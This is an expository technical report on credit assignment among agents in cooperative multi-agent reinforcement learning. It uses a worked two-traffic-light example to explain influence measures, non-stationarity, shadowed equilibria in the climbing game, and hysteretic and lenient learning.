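# Credit assignment among interdependent agents in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

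## Why a shared result is hard to divide among learning agents

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment and pursue a common goal. For example, each traffic light in a district can be an agent, with the common goal of keeping total delay low. Researchers have applied the same approach to columns of vehicles and to voltage control in power grids.

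Credit assignment between agents means working out how much each agent's actions contributed to the team's result, a problem that a lone agent does not face. Suppose delay across the district falls one morning after forty traffic lights have changed their timing. Some of the changes helped, some did nothing, and a few probably made delays worse, but the improvement from the others hid this. An agent that misjudges its contribution may drop a useful action because a neighbour made a mistake at the same moment, or keep a useless one because the other agents did well.

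### Markov games and the quantities agents learn from

The problem is usually modelled as a Markov game, which *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) introduced to the field. The older single-agent model could treat other agents only as parts of the environment with fixed behaviour. Littman studied a game between two opponents, but the framework applies equally well to teams.

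A Markov game has a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition rule, a reward function for each agent and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step, all agents act at once, and their actions together form the joint action. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the joint action, so no agent controls the next state alone. Rewards can also depend on the joint action, so an agent may not control its own reward either.

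The frame also assumes that team membership is fixed. Saleh Abadi and Soh (2025), in *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems*, relaxed this assumption in a small wildfire simulation where firefighting agents dropped out to recharge, new fires broke out and equipment wore down. Two standard algorithms learned unstably and performed much worse. Saleh Abadi and Soh attribute this to misassigned credit, though scores could also have fallen because the task became harder.

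An agent's policy is the rule, possibly random, by which it picks an action from what it observes. The return is the discounted sum of future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯, where a discount factor γ below 1 gives later rewards less weight. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The state value V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy would choose. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same state. Many training methods work by making actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

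The true values are unknown, so training uses a learned estimate of them, called the critic. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes the basic version, in which the training program scores an action by r + γV(s′) − V(s). This is the reward just received, plus the discounted estimate for the state the system reached, minus the estimate for the state it left. If the critic is accurate, this score equals the advantage on average.

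With several agents, the designer has to choose which reward goes into that formula. A local reward scores one agent's own part of the system, such as the delay at one junction. A team reward (also called a global reward) scores the whole system, and every agent receives the same number. Designers often get the team reward by adding up the local ones, but Le and Ta (2026) point out in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* that this loses the information about who contributed what. For example, a total of −10 could come from −6 and −4 or from −1 and −9.

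Most current methods rely on centralised training with decentralised execution. Training usually happens in a simulator, where the learning algorithm can read every agent's observations and actions. Afterwards each agent acts on its own observations alone. A critic is only needed in training, so unlike the policies, it can take the whole joint action as input. However, Amato notes that centralised critics, which use system-wide information, are theoretically equivalent under mild assumptions to critics that use one agent's information, and that in experiments they are often no better and sometimes worse.

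### Two traffic lights

An example with two traffic lights illustrates the problem. An upstream light U sends cars down a road to a downstream light D. Each light either holds or releases its queue without observing the other's next action. The rewards are penalties for delay, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| U | D | U's local reward | D's local reward | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
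| hold | hold | −6 | −4 | −10 |
| hold | release | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| release | hold | −2 | −12 | −14 |
| release | release | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The worst outcome is when U releases into a red light. Cars back up at D, and the queue grows long enough that U loses a point as well. The best outcome is when both release. There is only one step, so there are no future rewards and the action value of a joint action equals its reward.

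D should release whatever U does, because releasing raises the team reward by 4 if U holds and by 12 if U releases. Whether U should release depends on what D does, because U's release lowers the team reward by 4 if D holds and raises it by 4 if D releases.

Now suppose both lights learn from the team reward, starting from policies that choose each action half the time. The average team reward is −8, which an accurate critic will have learned, and both agents receive the same score, the team reward minus this average. This score has the wrong sign for U whenever U holds. If D releases, the team gets −6 and both agents receive +2, which makes both more likely to repeat what they did. That is right for D but wrong for U, because releasing would have brought the team to −2. If D also holds, the team gets −10 and both receive −2, which makes U less likely to hold in the one situation where holding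 was correct.

These errors cancel in the long run. U's scores are +2 and −2 for holding and +6 and −6 for releasing, so both actions average zero. That is the correct average for a light that cannot see its neighbour's random choices. The team reward is therefore an unbiased but noisy signal for U, which needs many rounds to average out the noise. Meanwhile, D is also learning, so its policy keeps changing.

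The noise gets worse as the team grows. Agogino and Tumer, in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, describe this with a ratio they call learnability, which is a reward's sensitivity to an agent's own actions divided by its sensitivity to the other agents' actions. When a large system shares one reward, learnability is low for nearly every agent.

We can roughly quantify this with the two lights. If D releases every time, U's release is worth a steady 4 points to the team. Suppose the city also has K unrelated junctions, each with a reward that fluctuates independently with a standard deviation of 3. Together they make the team reward fluctuate with a standard deviation of 3√K. For U's 4 points to stand out by two standard errors, U has to try each action about 4.5K times, which is 45 times with ten extra junctions and 450 times with a hundred, even though U's own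 task is the same. Le and Ta cite a similar theoretical result, in which the amount of experience any learner needs from a global reward can grow with the number of agents.

### Dependence, credit between agents, and credit over time

The question "Which agent mattered?" can mean any of three things, and a method that answers one can be useless for the others.

Dependence describes which agents affect which. *Detecting Influence Structures in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Pieroth, Fitch and Belzner, 2024) defines it through action values. One agent's actions matter to another if they change the other's reward directly, or change the state and so change its reward later. Either effect shows up in the second agent's action value, computed from its own rewards. If that value stays the same in every state whatever the first agent does, the second agent is independent of the first. Le and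 Ta express the same idea as a dependence graph, with an edge from one agent to another when the first can affect the second's next state. The edges are directed and can appear or disappear as the state changes, so two traffic junctions may be linked at rush hour but not at night.

By Pieroth and colleagues' test, each light in the example depends on the other, but D depends on U much more. When D holds, U's choice changes D's reward by 8 points. D's choice changes U's reward by 1 point, and only when U releases.

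They may instead want to know how much of the result each agent deserves, which dependence does not determine. U affects D whichever action D takes, since U's release lowers D's reward by 8 if D is holding and by 1 if D is releasing. But the release is bad for the team in one case and good in the other, because U's own saving also counts. Dependence as defined here has no sign, so it cannot show whether U's credit should be positive or negative. An agent can also deserve credit without affecting any other agent, as a junction on an isolated road deserves all the credit for its own queue.

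Dividing credit between agents raises a problem beyond their dependence on each other, because the shares need not add up to the team's result. In the worst outcome, −14, D's local reward accounts for 12 of the 14 points lost, but 8 of those 12 were lost only because U released. The team would have done 4 points better if U alone had held instead, and 12 points better if D alone had released. These gains sum to 16, more than the 14 points lost, yet switching both lights would have gained only 8. No single division of −14 follows from these figures, and the main families of credit methods differ largely in which comparison they use.

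Or they may want to know which past moment mattered. This problem, usually called temporal credit assignment, arises even with a single agent. Agogino and Tumer contrast a checkers player working out which moves won the game with a football team trying to judge one player's part in a victory. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the checkers kind of problem to Marvin Minsky in 1961 and leaves out multi-agent credit as a separate matter.

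The separation between credit over time and credit between agents is partly a convenience. Agogino and Tumer showed that a single agent's sequence of decisions can be rewritten as a team in which every state has its own agent, each making one decision. Assigning credit over time then becomes assigning credit between agents. Real teams usually have both problems at once, and Saleh Abadi and Soh describe the two signals as entangled when all agents share a reward. *TAR²* (Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues, 2025) treats both problems jointly for tasks in which the team gets one reward at the end. It multiplies that reward by a weight for each time step and then by a weight for each agent at that step. The time weights sum to one, and so do the agent weights within each step. One model learns both sets of weights, but the formula keeps them separate.

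From here on, this report covers dependence and credit between agents. The two lights act only once, so there is no question of which moment mattered.

### Why local rewards do not remove the problem

Rewarding U and D separately, each for only its own delay, speeds up learning because the hundred unrelated junctions no longer count toward U's reward. However, separate rewards do not eliminate the credit assignment problem.

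U's column shows one reason. Releasing improves U's local reward by 4 points when D holds and by 5 when D releases, so that reward always favours releasing. But when D holds, U's release also lowers D's reward by 8 points, and the local reward U learns from doesn't include that loss.

If each light followed its own local reward, both would end up releasing, which is the team's best outcome, because D's local reward also favours releasing. Local rewards do harm when D holds anyway, either because it has not learned yet or because a crash has blocked the road beyond it. U's local reward still favours releasing in those cases.

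The other reason is that an agent's local reward also depends on other agents' actions. D's reward for holding is −4 or −12, and U's action accounts for the entire 8-point difference. In *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures*, Ding and Pournaras (2026) argue that this coupling is the root of the credit assignment problem, and that it remains even when every agent has its own reward. Researchers often tie the problem instead to a shared reward that they cannot divide among agents.

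Their example is a congested traffic corridor where each intersection gets feedback on its own queue and waiting times. If the queue stays long, the intersection's own signal timing may be at fault, upstream intersections may be releasing too many cars, or the road downstream may be full. The local reward is equally poor in all three cases, but each calls for a different response. An intersection that cannot distinguish them may reinforce timing that has no effect, or overreact to congestion that its neighbours caused.

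This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and its importance depends on how tightly the agents are coupled. In the two-light table, releasing is the better action for D whatever U does, so U's interference does no lasting harm and only makes the size of the benefit harder to estimate. On a saturated corridor, a light's best action can depend on what its neighbours do. A central trainer that sees all states, actions and rewards can at least estimate what would have happened had one agent acted differently. Agents that learn separately, from their own observations, have much less information for making that estimate.

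Ding and Pournaras also describe how an intersection may have to accept delay for a while so that the corridor can recover from an accident, the opposite of a light that clears its own queue by delaying its neighbours. In the table, this happens when D is blocked and U holds, which gives U −6 instead of the −2 it could have had. The team is 4 points better off, but a learner that sees only U's local reward will treat the choice as a mistake.

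## Measuring which agents affect which

The basic way to measure how much one agent affects another is to change the first agent's action, hold every other agent's action fixed, and record how much the second agent's expected return changes. This is easy in a simulator, which can go back to the same state and run again with a different action. A live system, such as real traffic, can't be rerun from the same state, so the comparison has to come from a model or a learned critic.

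The reward table for the two lights shows how much each affects the other. U's choice changes D's reward by 8 or by 1, and D's choice changes U's reward by 1 or not at all, depending on what the other light does. A single figure for how much U affects D requires a rule for combining the two numbers. The obvious rule weights each number by how often its case occurs, so the result depends on the agents' policies as well as on the road.

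### Impact measurements

Pieroth and colleagues start from a quantity they call the impact sample. Take a state s and a joint action, and fix the actions of everyone except agent i, written a₋ᵢ. The impact sample of agent i on agent j is

max Qⱼ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − min Qⱼ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where the maximum and minimum run over agent i's possible actions aᵢ. It is the gap between the best and the worst that agent i could do to agent j at that moment. The total impact measurement (TIM) averages this gap over all the states and joint actions that occur in the long run. The state impact measurement (SIM) averages over the joint actions in one given state. SIM can reveal a link that the overall average hides, such as two junctions that interact only when the road between them is full.

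Unlike the Q used so far, theirs has no discount factor. It sums each later reward minus agent j's long-run average. This suits systems that run without end, such as energy networks.

The two lights have only one state, so TIM and SIM coincide, and the effect of the policies is easy to calculate:

| How often each light releases | U's impact on D | D's impact on U |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.5 | 0.5 |
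| 90% | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 99% | 1.07 | 0.99 |

At the start of training, U's impact on D is nine times D's impact on U. By the end, the two impacts are almost equal, although the road has not changed. An engineer who measured only the trained lights would conclude that they depend on each other weakly and equally, and would miss that D can lose 8 points because of U when D is blocked.

The measure does not weight agent i's actions by how often agent i takes them, so an action that U almost never chooses counts fully towards the maximum or minimum. TIM therefore measures how much an agent could affect its neighbour, which may be far more than it usually does.

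To estimate TIM, an observer needs to see the state, every agent's actions and agent j's reward. It uses these to train a critic for agent j; Pieroth and colleagues used SARSA, a standard algorithm that updates Q after each observed transition. At every step, the observer takes the critic's values for all the actions agent i could have taken, subtracts the smallest from the largest, and moves a running average slightly towards the result. Agent i doesn't have to try the alternatives at that step, because the critic has learned their values from other occasions. SIM needs a separate running average for each state. Because the estimate uses only agent j's reward, each agent can measure which others affect it without a central trainer.

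Pieroth and colleagues proved that the error in TIM is at most twice the critic's largest error over all states and actions. That largest error is unknown in any large system, which limits the bound's practical use. They also proved that, under a fixed policy, the running average converges to the TIM implied by the critic's final estimates, provided that the critic converges and every agent takes every action with positive probability in every state. TIM and SIM change continuously with the policies, so a small policy update does not abruptly invalidate an estimate.

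The first experiment used a randomly generated environment with five agents, five states and two actions each, small enough for the true values to be calculated. Estimation errors fell steadily over 50 runs, but more slowly when the policies were still learning. The final errors were largest where the fewest agents actually affected one another. Independent agents have zero impact on each other, and any error in the critic creates a gap between the maximum and the minimum, so their impact can only be overestimated.

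This problem gets worse as the number of actions grows. If the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, an agent with no influence will appear to have an impact of about 1.1σ if it has two actions and about 2.8σ if it has eight. One remedy is to add a dummy agent that has as many actions as the real agents but no influence. Its measured impact gives a noise floor, and real agents below it may well be independent.

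In the other experiment, three agents collected coins on a 10 × 10 grid. Agent 1 could make agents 2 and 3 lose two points each time it took one of their coins, agent 2 could do the same to agent 3, and agent 3 could penalise nobody. The estimates recovered this order, with agent 1 having a high impact on everyone, agent 2 on itself and agent 3, and agent 3 mainly on itself. The true impacts are unknown because agents can also block each other or take coins first, so the result is stronger evidence for the ranking than for the estimated values.

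### Effects that pass through other agents' responses

When agents act over several steps, an action can affect the outcome both by changing the environment and by changing what the other agents do next. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic et al., 2023) gives the example of an AI system that recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, while a clinician can override it. Suppose the patient dies, and a different recommendation would have prevented the death. The other treatment may have been better, or it may merely have prompted the clinician to step in. The AI's responsibility differs between these two cases, even though the total effect is the same.

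The two lights choose at the same moment, so neither can respond to the other. Suppose instead that D sees U's action and copies it, with the same rewards as before. Both hold, and the team gets −10. If U had released, D would have released too, and the team would have got −2. The total effect of U's alternative action is therefore +8. To find how much of this effect comes through D's response, we keep U holding but have D release, as it would have if U had released. The team then gets −6 instead of −10, so D's response accounts for +4.

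The general definition of an agent-specific effect follows the same steps. We first run the episode with the alternative action and record how the chosen agents respond. We then return to the original episode, keep the original action and all other agents' original actions, and change only the chosen agents' actions to the recorded responses. The resulting change in the outcome is the effect that passes through those agents.

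Letting U release while D keeps holding takes the team to −14, an effect of −4. This can't be the rest of the total effect, because +4 and −4 do not add up to +8. U's release is harmful when D holds and useful when D releases, so its effect through the environment depends on whether D has already responded. A follow-up paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), proves a formula that does add up, by measuring the environment's part with the responses already in place. With D releasing, U's own switch takes the team from −6 to −2, the missing +4.

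In their sepsis example, overriding the AI at step 10 would have saved the treatment with 82% probability. This effect passes partly through the later responses of the clinician and the AI (45.6%) and partly through the patient's condition (54.4%). Such percentages depend partly on which part is calculated first. If the environment's part came first in the traffic example, the same +8 would split into −4 for the environment and +12 for D's response.

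Data alone cannot answer these questions, because they concern what would have happened on one particular occasion. Suppose D releases half the time after U holds and half the time after U releases. D may ignore U, in which case it would have done the same thing this morning whatever U did. Or D may flip a coin and reverse its choice whenever U releases, in which case D would have acted differently every morning if U had. Both possibilities produce the same records. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that this problem is general when the outcome comes more than one step after the action, and that even experiments on the real system do not remove it.

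They avoid this problem by making two assumptions. One is exogeneity, which means that the random influences on different states and actions are independent, so no hidden factor affects several of them at once. The other is noise monotonicity, which means that each variable's possible values can be ordered so that a larger random draw never produces a lower value, whatever the circumstances. In the example, only the version in which D ignores U satisfies this second assumption. Under both assumptions, the observed probabilities determine the effect. However, Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that a model with noise monotonicity can match any observed behaviour, so such data cannot show that the assumption is false.

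One experiment tested what happens when the assumption fails. It used a game with a known causal model, in which six agents move through a small graph and try to spread out evenly. Small errors in the estimated policies, up to 0.05 in the probability of a random move, had little effect. A wrong ordering of actions could cause large errors, although exactly reversing the correct order did not.

The sepsis simulator experiment examined 9,197 alternative actions, each with a total effect of at least 0.8 on the chance of success. The effect passing through the clinician fell as the clinician's trust in the AI rose, and reached zero when the clinician never overrode the AI. An older technique, path-specific effects, still gave a nonzero effect through the clinician in that case, which makes no sense. Even at a trust level of 0.6, nearly 40% of the AI's selected actions had an effect above 0.75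 through the clinician. The pattern also held for five randomly chosen orderings. The simulator's true causal model was unknown, so this test shows that the measure behaves sensibly but not that its values are right.

The computation required currently limits the method to small teams. Dividing the effect exactly among individual agents means considering every subset of them, and the follow-up experiments used a few agents and a few dozen steps.

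### Swapping a partner's whole policy

Sometimes the practical question is how one agent's whole policy affects another agent. If the city replaces D's controller with another manufacturer's, U has to work with a partner it never trained with. Training U with many different partners would prepare it for this, but would take more computation. *Quantifying Agent Interaction in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost-efficient Generalization* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces a metric called the Level of Influence (LoI) to predict where the extra computation is worthwhile.

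LoI measures how much an agent's total reward R depends on which policy θ its partner uses, given the agent's own policy φ:

LoI = Σ P(φ) Σ P(θ) · D(P(R | θ, φ) ‖ P(R | φ)).

The outer sum runs over φ and the inner one over θ. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The formula compares the rewards the agent gets with one partner to those it gets with a mixture of all partners, then averages these comparisons. It is a form of mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If LoI is zero, the partner's policy makes no difference to the agent's reward.

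Chen and colleagues estimated it by training six policies through self-play, in which an agent learns by playing against copies of itself. They used one policy for the agent and the other five for its partners, with versions saved at different stages of training so that the partners varied in skill. Each pair played a few games, and the researchers used histograms of the rewards to approximate the distributions.

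They then compared self-play with training in populations of three and five, using four two-player games with four maps each, and tested all the resulting agents against the same set of unfamiliar partners. Training with varied partners generally helped more on maps with higher LoI. The map with the highest LoI and the largest gain differed between games. It was the large map in Chicken and the small one in Pure Coordination. The correlations between LoI and gain within the four games were 0.99, 0.94, 0.87 and 0.86.

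Those correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because each is calculated from only four points. By the usual test, a correlation of 0.87 or higher among four points arises by chance about 13% of the time, and only the correlation of 0.99 is significant at the 5% level. The agreement across all four games strengthens the evidence. A shorter version under the same title (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the map with obstacles and reports an average correlation of 0.85. On its figures, the correlation for Stag Hunt falls to about 0.67 without that map.

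Chen and colleagues also used LoI to divide 120 million training steps among the four maps of each game. They cut the obstacle map from an equal share of 30 million steps to 10 million and gave the other 20 million to the map with the highest LoI. Average performance was significantly better than with an equal split in three games, with no clear difference in Prisoner's Dilemma. But estimating LoI took another 30 million steps, which the equal split did not get. An estimate that needed only 10 million gave comparable results.

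The metric ranks maps within one game, and Chen and colleagues warn against comparing its values across games. Its estimates also vary a lot, partly because self-play may not produce a diverse set of partners.

### What mutual information leaves out

Mutual information is also the basis of earlier influence measures, which researchers mostly designed as bonus rewards for training. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) rewards an agent for changing what others do. The method takes the probabilities of another agent's next action given what the first agent did, then recomputes them for other actions the first agent might have taken and averages the results. Influence is the divergence between the actual probabilities and this average. Averaged over many situations, it equals the mutual information between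 the two agents' actions.

By this measure, the two lights in the original example have no influence on each other, because neither sees the other's choice, even though U can make D lose 8 points. If D copied U's actions, the influence would be high even if D's choice made no difference to anyone's delay.

In two games that give agents an incentive to exploit a shared resource, groups with the influence bonus collected more reward than groups without it. One agent learned to move only when apples were available, so its neighbour could infer from its movement that there were apples out of the neighbour's view. Jaques and colleagues caution that an agent may also influence others in uncooperative ways, so the bonus might not help in every task.

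*Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compares mutual information with a reward-based measure called the Value of Interaction. Mutual information here measures how much one agent's state and action help to predict another agent's next state. The Value of Interaction measures how much the second agent's expected return differs from what it would be on average if the first agent's state and action were unknown.

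The information measure and the Value of Interaction were both tested as bonuses in a maze with four rooms, where a switch in the first room opens the doors to the other three and only one of those rooms leads to a reward. After 7,400 training updates, the information bonus still treated all three doors alike. The Value of Interaction singled out the two of six switch-and-door pairs that mattered, and agents trained with it performed better. In tasks where every interaction led towards a reward, however, the simpler information measure did better.

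The traffic example shows that the amount of information D's reward carries about U's action doesn't measure how much that action affects the reward. Suppose U holds half the time. When D holds, its reward is −4 or −12 depending on U's action, so the reward carries one bit of information about that action. When D releases, its reward is 0 or −1, which also carries one bit. An effect of 8 points and an effect of 1 point therefore get the same score, and the score doesn't show whether U helped or hurt.

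Mutual information also shrinks when an agent becomes predictable. If U releases 99% of the time, its action has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so its measured influence on anything cannot exceed that, however much harm each release does. TIM would still measure the full gap between U's two actions, provided the critic has learned what happens when U holds.

### How the measurements go wrong

**Common causes.** Two agents can look connected because something else drives both. When demand rises in the morning, signal U may extend its green time while a queue grows at an unrelated junction across town, so the records show a strong association between U's timing and that queue. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) constructs such a case for a single learning agent and proves that a variable the agent cannot affect may share more information with its actions than one it does affect.

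Suppose hidden demand has a variance of 1, and U's timing and the distant queue each equal demand plus independent noise of variance 0.1. Suppose also that D's queue equals half of U's timing plus noise of variance 1. U's timing then shares 1.26 bits of information with the distant queue and only 0.18 bits with D's queue, even though it affects only the latter. More data would make the estimates of both figures more accurate but would not change their order.

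Choosing U's timing at random for a while exposes a common cause, because the link to the distant queue disappears while the link to D remains. If randomising a live junction is not allowed, a strong dependence between places with no road between them is a warning sign. TIM can make the same error if U's controller reacts to demand that is missing from the critic's inputs. Jaques and colleagues guard against this by including the influenced agent's observations and internal memory in the calculation, and agent-specific effects rule it out by assumption.

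The current policy can hide one agent's influence on another. If D nearly always releases, the records contain almost no cases in which U's release makes D lose 8 points. The average measured influence is therefore low, and the critic has too little data on the dangerous case to estimate its value correctly. Signs of this problem are very small counts for some combinations of actions and estimates that differ sharply between early and late versions of the policies. Measuring again with D forced to hold, or in states recorded from an accident, will reveal the missing influence.

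Averaging over situations makes rare effects look small, and a cut-off can then remove them entirely. *Credit Assignment and Efficient Exploration based on Influence Scope* (2025) counts an action as affecting part of the state only if their mutual information exceeds a threshold chosen in advance. It measures this over a broad range of situations, which helps to include unusual ones. But an effect of one bit that occurs in only 2% of situations averages at most 0.02 bits, so even a modest threshold would exclude it. Repeating the analysis with several thresholds shows which links depend on the threshold chosen.

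**Delayed effects.** Cars that U releases may need 40 seconds to reach D. If the lights act every 5 seconds, the effect appears eight steps later, and a measure that covers only the next step will not detect it. Jaques and colleagues note this limit in their own coordination scores, which cover only two consecutive steps. Measures built on Q include later effects, but a discount factor of 0.9 would reduce an 8-point loss eight steps away to about 3.4 points.

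Le and Ta, who use dependence graphs to choose which rewards an agent learns from, define the first meeting time as the smallest number of steps in which one agent's present state can affect another agent's state. A window shorter than this will always miss the effect. Without a known graph, one can lengthen the window step by step and check whether the measured influence rises. A sudden rise at eight steps, for example, suggests a travel delay, though longer windows also add more noise from everything else the agents do.

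Measuring influence over a longer window does not show whether that influence helps the team. *MAGIC* (2026) gives the example of agents hunting prey together, where a helpful action may bring its benefit only later, and an action that strongly affects a teammate's route may spoil the capture. Its method compares how an agent's actions affect its teammates over several steps, and uses the advantage to separate helpful influence from harmful influence.

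## Separating an agent's own effect from its neighbours' learning

How much one agent affects another depends on their current policies, which keep changing during training. An action can therefore become better or worse for an agent even though the road, the demand and the agent's own behaviour have not changed. This effect, called non-stationarity, does not average out with more data as the noise in a team reward does, because the older data were collected when the neighbours behaved differently.

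### Why the environment seems to change

Suppose agent i sees the whole state but not what the others are about to do. Chu, Chinchali and Katti (2020), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control*, write the transition probabilities it experiences as

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

The sum runs over every combination a₋ᵢ of the other agents' actions, and π₋ᵢ is the probability that they choose that combination. The true transition rule P is fixed, but agent i experiences an average of it weighted by the others' policies, so its apparent transition probabilities change as those policies change. The same averaging applies to its rewards. Most convergence proofs for single-agent learning don't apply here because they assume fixed probabilities.

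In the two-light example, let D release with probability p. If U releases, the team gets −2 with probability p and −14 otherwise, an average of −14 + 12p. If U holds, the average is −10 + 4p. The two averages are equal at p = 0.5.

| How often D releases | Value of U releasing | Value of U holding | Better action for U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −11.6 | −9.2 | hold |
| 50% | −8 | −8 | either |
| 90% | −3.2 | −6.4 | release |

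If U learned its values while D released 20% of the time, it will still rank holding 2.4 points above releasing when D reaches 90%, although releasing is now 3.2 points better. The mistake lasts because U seldom tries the action it ranks lower. If U picks a random action in 5% of rounds, it releases in one round out of forty. If it also moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward, the estimate for releasing needs about ten tries to overtake the one for holding, which takes about 400 rounds.

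The two lights eventually converge. Releasing is always the better action for D, so D's policy settles and U's value estimates stop changing. Training U on its local reward would have avoided the reversal, because that reward always favours releasing, but it omits the harm to D.

### The climbing game

In other games, learning leads to a poor outcome, and the standard example is the climbing game. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) used it to study agents that learn at the same time. Two agents each choose a, b or c, and both receive the payoff in the matching cell of the payoff matrix.

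| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1: c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is for both agents to choose a. But early in training each agent acts roughly at random, and with a random partner agent 1's expected reward is (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33 from a, −5.67 from b and 1.67 from c. Agent 2 also does best with c. These estimates are correct for each agent's current partner, but they lead both agents away from the best outcome.

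In Claus and Boutilier's simulation, both agents began by choosing c. One then found that b gave a higher payoff (6 instead of 5) while its partner kept choosing c. The other agent then switched to b too, which raised the payoff to 7. They stayed at this Nash equilibrium, where neither agent can improve the result by changing its own policy alone. If agent 1 tries a while its partner plays b, the team gets −30. Against a partner that mixes a and b, agent 1's best action is a only if the partner chooses a at least 73% of the time.

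Claus and Boutilier proved that, in repeated team games like this one, such learners almost surely reach an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one, if exploration and the learning rate decline suitably. Convergence can be very slow because each move towards an equilibrium depends on exploration, which becomes rarer over time.

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, identify five causes of such failures, including non-stationarity. They call the trap in the climbing game a shadowed equilibrium. If a single agent deviates from the good outcome, the penalty is so heavy that a mediocre but safe outcome looks better during learning. A Pareto-selection problem arises when there are several best outcomes and the agents must all aim for the same one. For example, two junctions might do equally well by both favouring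 north–south traffic or both favouring east–west, but badly if each favours a different direction.

Stochasticity means the environment is random, so an agent cannot tell bad luck from a change in its partner. The remaining cause, alter-exploration, is that other agents' random trials disturb what an agent learns. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one is exploring is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ε = 5%, this is about 10% for two lights and 87% for forty, so the agents in the larger group can observe how their learned policies work together in only about 13% of rounds.

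### Finding out whether neighbours' learning is the cause

The most direct check is to stop the neighbours from learning. After saving all the policies, the experimenter keeps every light except U fixed, has U try both actions in new rounds, and compares the results with the values used in training. With D fixed at 90%, the new averages should approach −3.2 and −6.4. If the critic still gives −11.6 and −9.2, U's credit is out of date. If the critic's values match the new averages, the problem has another cause.

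The check needs enough rounds to distinguish the 3.2-point gap from noise. For the gap to equal two standard errors, U has to try each action about six times if the reward covers only the two lights, and about 710 times if it also includes the hundred unrelated junctions from the earlier example.

Saved policies also help to separate U's own progress from D's. Suppose U goes from releasing 50% of the time to 80% between two points in training, while D goes from 20% to 90%. The average team reward rises from −10.4 to −3.84, and anyone watching only U would attribute the rise to its new policy. But running the new U with the old D gives −11.12, so U's change lowers the reward by 0.72 when D stays the same. With the new D, the same change raises it by 0.96. *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (Sun, Devlin and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of one-policy-at-a-time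 replacement to split the change in an agent's apparent transitions into the parts due to its own update and to the other agents' updates.

The age of the training data is also worth checking. Many algorithms store past rounds in a replay memory and repeatedly sample from it. Suppose U's memory mixes rounds from when D released 20% of the time with later rounds from when D released 90% of the time, and U tried both actions equally often in each period. If more than 57% of the rounds are old, the estimates rank U's actions wrongly.

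Oscillating policies are another sign. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Kuba and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which two agents choose 0 or 1. The team gets 2 if they choose differently, 0 if both choose 0 and −1 if both choose 1. When both mostly choose 0, each would do better by switching to 1 alone, but if both switch at once, the team gets −1. If they keep responding to each other's last policy, both then switch back to 0, and the cycle repeats forever. Plotting each agent's action probabilities in a fixed set of states will reveal such a cycle, which a smoothed curve of average reward can hide.

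### Discounting bad results

Some methods have an agent give less weight to rewards that are lower than expected, because a neighbour's exploration may have caused them. Distributed Q-learning, the extreme version, ignores any result worse than the best so far. With an added rule for choosing between equally good outcomes, it provably finds the best joint policy in a deterministic environment.

Pure optimism fails when rewards are random. In one variant of the climbing game, the agents receive 14 or 0 with equal probability when both choose b. An optimistic agent will record 14 for b and prefer it to the reliable 11 for a, although the average payoff when both choose b is still 7.

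Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues developed, computes the usual target, δ = r + γ max Q(s′, u), where u runs over the agent's own actions in the next state. It moves the current estimate towards δ at rate α if δ is at least as high as the estimate, and at a smaller rate β if δ is lower.

If α is ten times β, D releases 20% of the time and the steps are small, U's estimates settle near −5.4 for releasing and −7.1 for holding, instead of the true −11.6 and −9.2. U therefore keeps releasing while D learns, and is still releasing when D improves. In the climbing game, the same ratio makes both agents rank action a first, even against a random partner. At a ratio of 7 or below, at least one of them no longer does.

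The method assumes that bad results come mostly from neighbours' learning, which will soon end. If D holds 80% of the time because of a permanent obstruction, U will keep releasing even though this loses the team 2.4 points a round, and more data will not correct the mistake.

Lenient learning tries to avoid this by making the optimism temporary. Each action has a temperature that falls every time the agent selects it, and the agent ignores fewer bad results as the temperature drops. By the end, it estimates each action's average result. The designer must set interacting schedules for leniency and exploration. Matignon and colleagues left lenient learners out of their experiments because they were too difficult to tune.

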